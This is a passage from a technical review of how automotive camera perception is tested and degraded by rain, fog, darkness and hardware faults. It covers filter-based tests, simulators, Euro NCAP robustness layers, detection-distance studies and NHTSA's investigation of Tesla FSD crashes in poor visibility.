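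The filters also distort the scores. As rain strength rises, the confidence of all four detectors drops abruptly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the filter, since four different detectors are unlikely to share the same two weak points. Three of the average rain scores are close to 0.40 and the fourth is 0.62, so the scores may partly reflect where the filter's effect jumps. With snow, confidence falls sharply at the first step and then rises again. A detector can therefore fail at 0.025 and work again at 0.30, but the first failure coefficient records only the 0.025.

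Another weakness is that the test follows only the object that the detector recognises best. A distant pedestrian can vanish from the output without affecting the score, as long as the detector still finds the large car in front. If two cars swap places in the ranking, the test can record a failure even though the detector has found both. The test also compares each result with the detector's own result on the clear image, so an object missed there never counts.

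A fog strength of 0.70 doesn't correspond to a known visibility in metres, nor a rain strength of 0.40 to a known rainfall in millimetres per hour. Pettersen and Zhu say the strengths must be calibrated to these units before practical use. Until then, the scores can be used to compare detectors under one set of filters, but a carmaker can't use them to decide when to switch a system off.

### Scenarios written by a language model

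A filter library contains only the effects that its programmers thought of. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose about 10,000 disturbances, from fog and glare to dead pixels and an overheated sensor. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, then redraws real camera images to match each description. The language model also sets how far the generator can depart from the original. A third model, CLIP, scores how well each image matches its description, and the software discards poor matches.

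The process expanded 796 small original images, taken by a toy-sized robot on an indoor-scale track, into a dataset of about 350,000. The network under test, a ResNet-18, predicts the position of the lane centre in the image. In units scaled to the image size, its root-mean-square error was about 0.105 on clean images and 0.180 to 0.209 on generated low-light, rain and fog images. The share of predictions within 0.10 of the true position fell to 31% in the worst case, while 66% to 75% stayed within 0.20.

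Pasandideh and Rettberg describe the change from 0.105 to 0.209 as a 99% increase, but their other main measure, R², implies a much smaller one. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true positions. It fell from about 0.85 to 0.755, so the squared error rose from about 15% to 24.5% of the variance. If the true positions were equally spread out in both tests, the root-mean-square error rose by a factor of √(0.245/0.15), or 1.28, which is a 28% increase. Both increases cannot be right for the same positions and the same definition of error, so either the test images differed in more than the disturbance or the two errors were calculated differently.

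Severity is also hard to control with this method. The worst result came from a scenario labelled "slight" fog, while another fog scenario was among the mildest. A generator that redraws the whole picture can also move a lane line. The recorded lane centre would then be wrong, and the test would count the generator's mistake as the network's error. CLIP does not detect this, because it compares the picture with the description and not with the original road.

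Generated images are therefore useful for finding disturbances that nobody had listed, but less useful for measuring how much each one degrades perception. The "hardware faults" among them are only pictures of what a fault might look like. An image of an overheated sensor tests how the network responds to that image while running on an intact computer.

### Driving simulators

A simulator stores the road, the vehicles and the weather as a three-dimensional model and renders a new camera image for each position of the car. Engineers can repeat a drive with one setting changed, and they know the true position of every object. Steering the car changes the next image. Realism depends on which effects the programmers included. A simulator may show a wet road and a dimmer sun but leave out sensor noise, drops on the windscreen or LED flicker.

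Rendering images and running the full perception software takes a lot of computing power, so many industrial simulators skip both and give the control software a list of the objects in view, with correct positions. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ideal sensing" and argues that it makes a car look safer than it is, because the simulated perception never misses anything in view.

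Fei and colleagues add errors to the list of objects that the simulated car reacts to. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, estimates how much contrast and sharpness remain after the effects of fog, rain, distance and the camera. Their rule of thumb is that a contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 is too low for detection and one above 6 is normally enough. At each time step, the software uses these probabilities to delete, move or resize objects in the list. The model was built from physical relationships and engineering assumptions without being fitted to recorded data, so its error rates are only as good as those assumptions.

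This shortcut makes it practical to run many weather tests, but it does not help with faults in a perception network, because the simulation contains no network whose weights could have a bit flipped. Engineers could add a second list of errors for the faults, but they would have to assume how the two kinds of error combine, which is what a combined test is meant to measure.

### Rigs with the car's real computer

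A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects a simulator to the kind of computer that would sit in the car. The images are still artificial, but the driving software runs with the real processor's delays. In *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a workstation runs the open-source driving simulator CARLA and sends three or six camera streams, at 10 images a second, to a small Nvidia computer, which returns control commands 100 times a second.

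The rig can misalign the cameras or delay images until the perception software discards them. It can also use software tools to flip bits in the registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. Because these flips are deliberate, the rig shows what a flip does but not how often one would occur by itself.

FaultGene is a language model trained to write such tests, which are slow to prepare by hand. It takes a working scenario in the scenario language Scenic, along with a fault's type, starting point and severity, and writes a new version that includes the fault but keeps the road, the vehicles and the manoeuvre. During training, the developers ran its drafts on the rig, compared videos of the runs with hand-built tests, and had the model correct drafts that failed to run or showed no effect of the fault. They used 600 combinations of scenario and fault for training and kept 200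 others for evaluation.

For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, 96% of the final model's scenarios compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so 89% were usable. With an untrained model, 68% compiled and 81% of those ran to the end, so 55% were usable. The faults also had similar effects in the generated and hand-built tests, though the match was closer for some manoeuvres than others. When the rig dropped 10% of camera images, the car completed 94% of vehicle-following drives in the hand-built tests and 92% in the generated ones. For overtaking, the manoeuvre most sensitive to lost images, the figures were 55% and 62%. FaultGene therefore ranked the manoeuvres correctly but understated the effect of lost images on overtaking.

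Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparation time falls from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. Each run still takes 12 minutes on the rig, so the total time for 1,000 runs covering 20 fault types falls only from 440 hours to 203. The published tests vary the fault and the manoeuvre but not the weather. Scenic can also describe environmental conditions, so the same rig could in principle vary the weather as well as the fault.

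### Test tracks and Euro NCAP's robustness layers

On a test track, a real car with its own camera and computer drives towards dummy pedestrians and soft replica vehicles. Robots steer so precisely that the car stays within 5 cm of its planned path on straight sections. Weather is much harder to control, so standard tests avoid bad weather. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that awards cars safety stars, sets its test conditions in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026). The track must be dry, with no rain or snow, and visibility must be above 1 km. Daylight tests need more than 2,000 lux, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sun.

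In 2026 Euro NCAP added robustness layers, variations on these standard tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned to a few fixed test points could score well and still fail after small, realistic changes. One group of layers varies the driving situation, for example the target's speed or angle, and test laboratories check a random selection on the track. The other group concerns perception and includes rain, fog, dirt, night, sun glare, headlamp glare and roadside clutter. For these, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's data.

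Some perception layers would be easy to check on a track. In one headlamp-glare test in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a pedestrian dummy crosses the road from the far side at night. A stationary car faces the test vehicle with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 m behind the dummy's path. Euro NCAP can request a glare test like this one, and also a night test at 1 lux. There is no track test for rain, fog or sun glare.

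The evidence for those conditions can be limited. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks manufacturers for at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, for every type of road user and condition they claim. The template also has fields for distances driven and detection rates, but manufacturers can leave some of them empty, for instance if the figures are commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP states that the template is not meant for comparing manufacturers. Three clips can show that a system sometimes recognises a cyclist in rain, but they give almost no information about how often it fails to.

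Weather also carries little weight in the rating. Robustness layers make up about a tenth of the score for frontal collisions. For the test with a stationary car ahead, Euro NCAP awards up to 1.5 points, of which 0.15 are for robustness, split equally among eight layers. One layer covers all adverse weather, which is therefore worth 0.15/8, or about 0.02 points.

In early trials with four cars, Palao and colleagues found that changing the target's speed, angle or starting position usually worsened performance more than changes affecting perception. Some cars also reacted much worse when a parked car or a few traffic cones stood near the road. The variations listed for these trials do not include darkness, rain or fog, so the results do not show that bad weather matters less than the target's position or movement.

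Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested the sensors in isolation in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. They mounted one production-grade camera and one long-range radar on a saloon car, had a robot drive it towards targets, and recorded the objects each sensor reported. The camera had a field of view of 52 by 42 degrees, and satellite positioning gave the true positions to within 2 cm. For each sensor reading, they took the reported object nearest to the target and rejected it only if it was off by both more than 5 m and more than 15% of the true distance. A car 100 m away therefore counted as detected even if it was reported 14 m from its real position, although a separate measure of accuracy included the error.

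Even with this generous rule, the camera detected targets clearly less often at night, and its distance and speed errors grew. Turning the target at an angle reduced the camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 m and increased its distance errors at closer range. The performance of the radar, which sends out its own radio waves, hardly changed. In the crossing tests, neither sensor detected the target early enough for a useful comparison.

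Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying better sensors. That may hold for changes in the target's speed or position, but it seems to conflict with their own result for the camera at night. They also left out rain, fog and sun glare, which they expect to have a significant effect.

### Changing only the condition

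Rainy and dry runs can show whether rain makes a fault more harmful only if they are otherwise identical. The same car should follow the same road in the same traffic, with the same fault in the same bit. The random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate its "random" choices, must also stay the same. Otherwise another car may brake in one run but not the other.

Rain can introduce other differences that go unnoticed. If the simulator also reduces tyre grip, the car may take a bend wider for reasons unrelated to perception, so grip should stay fixed or vary in a separate test. A brief fault should start at the same point on the road rather than at the same time, because the car may drive more slowly in rain. Some simulators do not repeat a drive exactly even with the same seed, which several fault-free runs will reveal. If those runs differ from each other by 4 cm, a 3 cm shift in a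 run with a fault cannot be attributed to the fault.

Suppose a team tests each of 1,000 faults on three roads in daylight, at night and in rain. That takes 3 × 3 × 1,000 = 9,000 runs, plus at least one fault-free run for each of the nine combinations of road and condition. At 23 seconds a drive, the length Hegde and colleagues used in Turin, the faulty runs add up to 57.5 hours of simulated driving. On a rig that needs 12 minutes per run, the same runs would take 1,800 hours, or 75 days without a break.

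Since 1,000 faults are only a sample of all possible ones, the measured failure rate has a sampling error. For a failure rate p measured on n randomly chosen faults, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 20 of 1,000 faults cause a failure in daylight, the failure rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The true rate is probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%, the usual 95% range of two standard errors either way. If 30 of 1,000 faults cause a failure in rain, the rate is 3%, with a range of about 1.9% to 4.1%. If the team had drawn a new set of faults for rain, this difference could easily be due to chance.

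Testing the same faults in both conditions makes a difference between them much easier to detect. Suppose 18 faults cause a failure in both, 2 only in daylight and 12 only in rain, while the other 968 never cause one. Only the 14 faults that cause a failure in just one condition help to compare the two. If the condition made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to cause its failure in daylight or in rain. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur only 1.3% of the time, so rain probably does matter on this road.

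Even if none of the 1,000 sampled faults causes a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. That would be about 760,000 harmful bits among the roughly 254 million in YOLOP's weights.

Testing more faults does not make up for testing on too few roads. Running the same 1,000 faults on three roads gives 3,000 results per condition, but these are not 3,000 independent samples, and the three roads may not include a tunnel or a sharp bend. Testing too few weather settings causes a similar problem. A test at one rain intensity only shows what happens at that intensity, and the results could differ in a drizzle or a cloudburst.

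### Does simulated weather affect a network as real weather does?

The main objection to these methods is that a network may respond differently to artificial rain than to real rain. The concern is clearest for darkness. In Pettersen and Zhu's test, all four detectors kept working until the filter had removed nearly all the light, and they conclude that the detectors can operate effectively at night. Perez and colleagues' camera did much worse on a real track at night. The two studies used different detectors and scenes, so the contrast does not measure the filter's error, but the contrast does have a good physical explanation.

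A filter that scales down the pixel values of a daytime photograph reduces signal and noise by the same factor. A pixel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 keeps most of that ratio until so few brightness levels remain that rounding destroys the detail. At a twentieth of the original brightness, 200 levels become 10. This fits the sudden collapse that Pettersen and Zhu observed at 90% to 95% strength. At night, a real sensor collects fewer electrons, so the ratio falls to 10 or less. The filter also adds no headlamps, flare or motion blur, so its dark pictures lack most of what makes night difficult.

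Fog gives more encouraging results. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019), Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on purely artificial foggy scenes. Pettersen and Zhu cite this as a sign that artificial weather can prepare networks for real weather, but they also note other research in which it helped little or reduced performance on clear images. Training images only need to share some features with real fog to be useful, whereas a test meant to measure a failure rate must also degrade images as much as real fog does.

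Simulations that model the light and the sensor should match real camera images more closely than filters applied to finished photographs do. For example, Liu and colleagues' simulated night images reproduced the trade-off between exposure and headlamp flare, so such a simulator can at least show in which direction a change in exposure will shift the result.

For tests that combine weight faults with bad weather or poor light, researchers can check part of the gap between simulation and reality without new driving. They can first compare the fault-free network's errors on simulated and real images of similar scenes, at the same measured visibility or light level. They can then add the weight faults used in simulation to the network while it processes real recordings from night and rain. They cannot tell from the recordings where the car would have gone, but they can tell whether a fault that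 shifts the detected lane lines in simulated rain also shifts them in real rain.

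## How much worse does perception become in bad light and weather?

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far away ten neural networks could reliably recognise a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian. It used images taken at distances from 4 to 250 m on a test road in Virginia, where towers can produce artificial rain. The networks' average distance for the car fell from 77 m in dry daylight to 62 m in daytime rain and 21 m in rain at night. The tests involved no hardware faults, so these losses come from light and weather alone.

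### Detection distance on a rainy test road

The measure starts with a score for each image: the IoU of the predicted and true outlines, multiplied by the network's confidence. An outline with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.75 scores 0.6. Scores fall with distance, but they also vary between images taken at almost the same distance. Jiang and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the mean score, find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes markedly, and calculate a standard deviation for each stretch in between. The perception characteristics distance is then

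PCD = the largest distance at which P(score > y) > p,

where y is the required score and p is the required probability of reaching it.

Suppose the mean score at 60 m is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, 84% of them exceed 0.5, so the network passes at 60 m if p is 80%. If rain doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean, only 69% exceed 0.5 and the network fails. Comparing the mean scores would not reveal this difference.

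The result depends on y and p, so the study averages the distance over many combinations of the two. Because these include both strict and lenient settings, an average of 20 m does not mean that the network detects nothing beyond 20 m. The average is better suited to comparing conditions than to deciding when a car must brake. The definition is also flawed because it takes the largest distance that passes, even if some shorter distances fail.

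The rain itself is less certain than the distances. The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives two intensities, 20 and 40 mm per hour, while the main paper gives 64 mm per hour for all the rainy runs. The results are not split by intensity, so they cannot show how much range each extra millimetre costs. There were three lighting settings: daylight, night, and night under LED streetlights. The networks had learned from general image collections and received no extra training for this road. Five of them draw boxes and five mark an object's exact pixels. For the car, the average distances in metres were:

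| Network | Dry day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxes* | | | | |
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| *Pixels* | | | | |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.8 | 67.2 | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 24.9 | 51.9 |
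| SOLOv2 | 36.6 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Mask2Former | 107.1 | 107.0 | 22.2 | 30.6 |
| RTMDet | 43.5 | 35.3 | 14.1 | 21.8 |

A network's result in dry daylight is a poor guide to its performance on a rainy night. Of the five box detectors, Deformable DETR has the longest range in dry daylight, but it loses 96% of that range on a rainy night and then has by far the shortest. GLIP has the shortest range in dry daylight and the longest on a rainy night.

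Daytime rain does not seem to affect Mask2Former's performance, but the comparison slightly favours the rainy run. The dry images end at 214 m and the rainy ones at 241 m, so the network could not score a distance beyond 214 m in the dry run.

The distances for the pedestrian, again in metres, are much shorter:

| Network | Dry day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
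| *Boxes* | | | | |
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |
| *Pixels* | | | | |
| Mask R-CNN | 21.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| SOLOv2 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Mask2Former | 23.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
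| RTMDet | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

Rain appears to help GLIP by day, but probably only because the distances are so uncertain. Each condition has only a few hundred images of a single dummy, many taken moments apart, and the rainy daylight run has fewer taken at close range. All five pixel-marking networks scored zero on the rainy night even when the pedestrian was large and close, which is suspicious because four of the five box detectors had an average precision of 0.59 or more on such images. The cause may be darkness alone or an error in the pixel labels for that run.

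Streetlights increased the detection range for the car in nine of ten networks but reduced it for the pedestrian in all five box detectors. The study does not explain this difference. Light reflected from the wet road may have made the pedestrian stand out less, but a test with one dummy in one position is not enough to confirm this. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, and pilot tests showed that the poncho made it easier to see. A pedestrian in a dark coat would probably be harder to detect.

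### Does rain cost more at night than by day?

Rain reduced the average range for the car by 15 m during the day. The dataset covers rainy nights but no dry ones, so it is unknown whether rain reduced the range more at night than by day, or whether the effects of rain and darkness simply add.

If rain and darkness each removed a fixed number of metres, the dry-night range would be 36 m, which is the wet-night range of 21 m plus the 15 m lost to rain by day. If each removed a fixed share, it would be about 26 m, since rain by day left 80% of the range and 21/0.8 is 26. A dry-night range of 60 m would mean that rain shortens the range by 39 m in the dark, far more than by day. The two definitions of "no interaction" give dry-night ranges 10 m apart, so researchers have to choose one before they can claim that conditions reinforce each other.

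In the Virginia data, rain and darkness together appear to be much worse than rain alone. Among the rainy runs, the car's range was on average 41 m shorter at night than during the day, nearly three times the loss from rain in daylight.

### A stop sign in fog and darkness

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested whether a car would detect a stop sign in time to brake (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They simulated a car approaching the sign at 48 km/h (30 mph) and recorded the confidence of five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. The car passes if the mean confidence reaches 0.75 before the sign is 25.55 m away, the stopping distance on a dry road, and stays at or above that level.

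The first round had 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4), covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, with the sign either clear or hidden to one of three degrees. A second round of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles. Fog and a low sun did the most harm.

"Low sun" is a misleading name for the second factor. The three sun heights in the first round were 57, 23 and −10 degrees, and at −10 degrees the sun is below the horizon and cannot shine into a camera. The finding is about fog and darkness, and it agrees with the Virginia results on darkness. It does not measure glare from a sun just above the road.

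The ranking also depends partly on how much the five detectors disagreed with one another, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as an indication of trouble. But the detectors also agree when they all miss the sign, so a condition that makes all five miss it could look better on this measure than one that makes only three miss it. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

Selected cases help to separate the weather from the obstacles. The last column gives the distance at which confidence finally rises above 0.75 and stays there:

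| Sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Lasting confidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | Under 13.6 m |
| Partly hidden by ambulance | Rainy day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by ambulance | Rainy night | About 0 | 12.6 m |
| Partly hidden by ambulance | Night, cloud, rain and fog | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by tree | Heavy rain, fog, sun at 10° | 0.70 | 8 m |
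| Altered colour and texture | Clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour and texture | Dense fog, sun at 10° | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the fourth case described by Vassilev and colleagues, an ambulance blocking the view delays detection to about 13 m even in perfect weather. Adding night, cloud, rain and fog shortens that distance by only another metre or two, because weather makes little difference once the view is blocked. This hardly supports their description of the case as several challenges compounding one another. The altered sign is better evidence of a combined effect, because fog and a low sun cut the confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. But without the result for an unaltered sign in the same fog, we can't tell how much of that drop is due to the combination.

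The pass mark is strict because it requires near-unanimous agreement among the five detectors. If three are completely sure of the sign and two miss it, the mean is 0.6 and the car fails. A car that trusted the best of the five would therefore brake earlier than the distances suggest. The mark is too lenient for rainy scenes, however, because it uses the dry-road stopping distance for them too.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the detectors all missed the sign until it was closer than the car's 19 m stopping distance. At 10 mph, they detected it at 28 m, but their mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before recovering. These drives confirm that confidence can fluctuate outside a simulator, but none took place in bad weather.

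### What a lost metre of range costs

The stopping distance has two parts. The car first travels at full speed while the system reacts, then brakes. With speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and friction coefficient f, Vassilev and colleagues use

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

They put the friction coefficient f at 0.7 to 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 on wet or icy asphalt. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a drop in f from 0.75 to 0.25 lengthens the stopping distance from 26 to 51 m. Rain therefore both shortens the distance at which the camera recognises an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

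A car travelling at 80 km/h with a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, within the average range that the study cites for automated cars, covers 80 × 0.9 / 3.6 = 20 m before the brakes act. On a dry road with f = 0.75, braking takes another 34 m, for a total of 54 m. On a wet road with f = 0.5, braking takes 51 m, for a total of 71 m. If the perception network recognises a stationary vehicle at 90 m in dry weather and at 60 m in rain, the car stops 36 m before the vehicle in dry weather, but in rain it needs 11 m more than it has.

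The speed at which it hits the vehicle follows from the same formula. Braking removes the same amount of s² with every metre, so as long as the brakes act before the impact,

impact speed = √(250 × f × missing metres).

With 11.2 m of braking distance missing and f = 0.5, the car hits at √1,400, or 37 km/h. It hits at 11 km/h if just 1 m is missing, while going from 10 to 11 missing metres adds less than 2 km/h. The first missing metre adds the most impact speed because a braking car covers its last metres slowly, which gives it more time to lose speed over each one.

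Unsteady detection also increases the distance a car travels before braking. If the software processes 20 images a second and waits for five consecutive images before it brakes, a car at 80 km/h travels another 5.6 m. Each drop in confidence may restart the count, which is a good reason to include scatter in the measure, as the Virginia study does.

### Crashes on public roads

The best-documented field evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-only system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The preliminary stage began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage in March 2026, lists nine such crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's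 responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began updating its software for detecting poor visibility the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that gaps in its data kept it from finding all such crashes, so NHTSA suspects that the true number is higher. Just Auto reports that NHTSA is examining six more.

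In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA is examining whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond, according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026). In July it sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, and on 6 August its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time to answer some of them. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

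These crashes show that a camera-based system in customers' hands can fail in glare or dust without warning the driver, which no simulator could have established. They are often cited as proof that cameras alone are not enough, but it is harder to say how much the camera is to blame. A crash of this kind requires a poor image, a network that misses the obstacle, monitoring software that fails to raise the alarm and a driver who does not step in. The alleged defect concerns the monitoring software.

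The way the crashes were selected also limits the evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear, such as dust in the air. According to a footnote, wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some light sources. The nine crashes therefore provide little evidence about the rainy nights that did so much damage in Virginia.

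NHTSA has also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather. Even complete answers would therefore not let anyone calculate FSD's crash rate per million kilometres in fog, or compare it with the rate for human drivers, who also crash more when visibility is poor.

Other requests could reveal more. NHTSA wants the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, or comparable test data if Tesla has no such figures. It also wants video from each crash. Engineers could run those recordings through the same software to see when it first detected the vehicle ahead. The network is at fault if it misses a vehicle that a person can see in the recorded image, and the camera or its exposure control is at fault if the vehicle is lost in a saturated patch.

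### What reduces the losses?

Perception gets worse in bad light and weather partly because some information never reaches the sensor, and partly because the network was trained on too few images taken in such conditions. More training can fix only the second problem. In the night tests by Vijayakumar and colleagues, for example, retraining made up for unusual gamma settings but not for distance.

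The most direct way to train a network for bad conditions is with labelled real images of rain, fog and night. These are expensive, so developers also train on synthetic weather, as Hahner and colleagues did with fog. A network trained this way learns to respond to fainter edges, which can also make it mistake shadows and stains for objects on a dry day. Including clear images in the training limits the drop in clear-weather performance that Pettersen and Zhu mention, but only a separate test in clear weather can show whether any drop remains.

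The Virginia results are weak evidence that varied training helps. Grounding DINO and GLIP, the two box detectors that link images to text, had the longest ranges on the rainy night for both the car and the pedestrian. They also differ from the other three detectors in design, so training may not be the reason. GLIP's advantage on the rainy night came with a shorter range in clear weather. On the dry day, its range for the car was 60 m, against 105 m for Deformable DETR. If these were true detection ranges, both would be long enough in town, where a car at 50 km/h stops within 26 m on a dry road, but not on a motorway, where a car at 120 km/h needs 107 m.

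Developers can adapt a trained network to new conditions, such as foggy roads, without labelled images. They run the network on new images and use its most confident outputs as if they were correct labels for further training. This works as long as confidence is a good guide to correctness, because the network will repeat any confident mistakes it trains on. Confidence was not a good guide in Molloy and colleagues' denoising test.

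Image restoration removes haze, noise or rain streaks from the input without changing the network. Removing haze can make a foggy image look more like the clear images the network was trained on, but it also amplifies noise. Restoration and retraining partly address the same mismatch between input and training images, so the gain from using both should be less than the sum of their separate gains.

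More light adds information. On the rainy night, streetlights raised the average range for the car from 21 to 28 m, a gain of 36%, and doubled it for ConvNeXt-V2. But they help only where a city has installed them, and they may not benefit every object, since the distances for the pedestrian were shorter.

Accepting less certain detections can also extend the range. Jiang and colleagues suggest low confidence thresholds, of 0.1 to 0.3, for emergency braking for pedestrians, because missing one is so dangerous. Low thresholds also make the car brake more often for things that are not there, even in clear weather. Their test could not measure how often this would happen, because every image contained the target and only the network's best guess counted. Tesla faces the same trade-off, and NHTSA has asked which changes the company made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether they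 caused more missed objects.

Radar avoids some of these problems. Darkness hardly affected it in the track tests by Perez and colleagues, and its radio waves pass through fog and rain far more easily than light does. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also works in the dark, but Vassilev and colleagues note that drops can interfere with it in heavy rain. Tesla stopped relying on radar from mid-2021. One of the papers it gave the regulator, NHTSA, is titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has asked for the test records behind it.

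How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose that on a rainy night the camera misses 40% of obstacles and the radar 10%, independently of each other. If either one can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. If both must detect the obstacle, it misses 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%, which is worse than the camera alone. But requiring both reduces false alarms. If the camera raises one in 1% of empty scenes and the radar in 5%, again independently, the car brakes needlessly in about 6% of them under the first rule and in 0.05% under the second. A carmaker that wants few false alarms on sunny days may therefore choose the rule that misses more obstacles on rainy nights. The Virginia team recorded radar and lidar on the same runs as the camera, so its data could show how often each sensor detects what the others miss.

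The simplest remedy is to slow down. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car that recognises obstacles at 60 m can stop in time from 72 km/h, while one that recognises them at 30 m can stop in time from 48 km/h. To choose a safe speed, the car has to estimate accurately how far it can currently see, which FSD apparently did not do in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

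## What do hardware faults do to the camera image and the network's output?

A cracked lens or a hot pixel degrades the image the perception network receives, much as rain or glare does. A flipped bit in the computer leaves the image intact but corrupts the network's calculations. The output can then contain errors unlike those caused by bad weather, such as hundreds of boxes marking objects that do not exist.

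### Lenses, colours and late images

The catalogue *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, from November 2026, sorts sensor faults into five classes by cause. Hardware faults are physical damage, such as a cracked lens or dead pixels. Environmental faults come from outside sources such as rain, glare and dirt. Calibration faults include a camera knocked out of alignment, and software faults are errors in the camera's firmware. Synergistic faults are combinations of faults. An accompanying toolkit can add 41 disturbances to camera images, including 15 hardware faults and 3 synergistic ones.

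A crack bends and scatters light along its length, which creates false edges that stay in the same place in every image. Mist on the lens blurs the picture and lowers its contrast. In the catalogue's main example of a synergistic camera fault, the crack also lets moisture in, and light scatters at both the crack and the droplets. The pattern changes as the mist comes and goes, so monitoring software may misclassify it as a normal change in the scene. The other two camera combinations are a shifted mounting in fog and a delayed image superimposed on the current one.

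These combinations are theoretical pairings of single faults. The catalogue contains no measurements of a real lens that was both cracked and misted, and no tests of a perception network on the altered images. Its four severity levels do not correspond to measured damage. The catalogue gives plausible reasons to think that faults and weather interact, but it cannot show whether their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. The toolkit could help engineers test this, because the driving recordings it uses include real rain and snow, to which they can add the effect of a cracked lens.

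Colour reconstruction can fail because of a defective colour filter on the sensor or an error in demosaicing. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) tested several object detectors on images with simulated camera failures. Splitting each pixel into separate red, green and blue contributions reduced most detectors to an average precision of 0%, though Disp R-CNN still reached 89% for 2D boxes and 43% for 3D boxes. Some detectors could not process the altered images at all, so the zeros partly reflect an unreadable input format as well as the loss of colour. Dead pixels and banding, which draws stripes across the image, had little effect.

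Late images are harder to notice because each one has no visible fault. When a camera stream freezes, the last good image keeps arriving, and the network's output is correct for a scene the car has already left. The toolkit also simulates delays of 1, 2, 4 or 8 images, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at 10 images a second. At 100 km/h, the car travels 3 to 22 m in that time. A controller that steers by old images keeps correcting an offset that is already gone, so the car can start to weave.

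### Why hot pixels show at night

A hot pixel reports light that is not there. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review of ways to date photographs by their sensor defects, describes hot pixels as the most common defect. It models the output of such a pixel as

output = gain × (light × exposure time + dark current × exposure time + offset),

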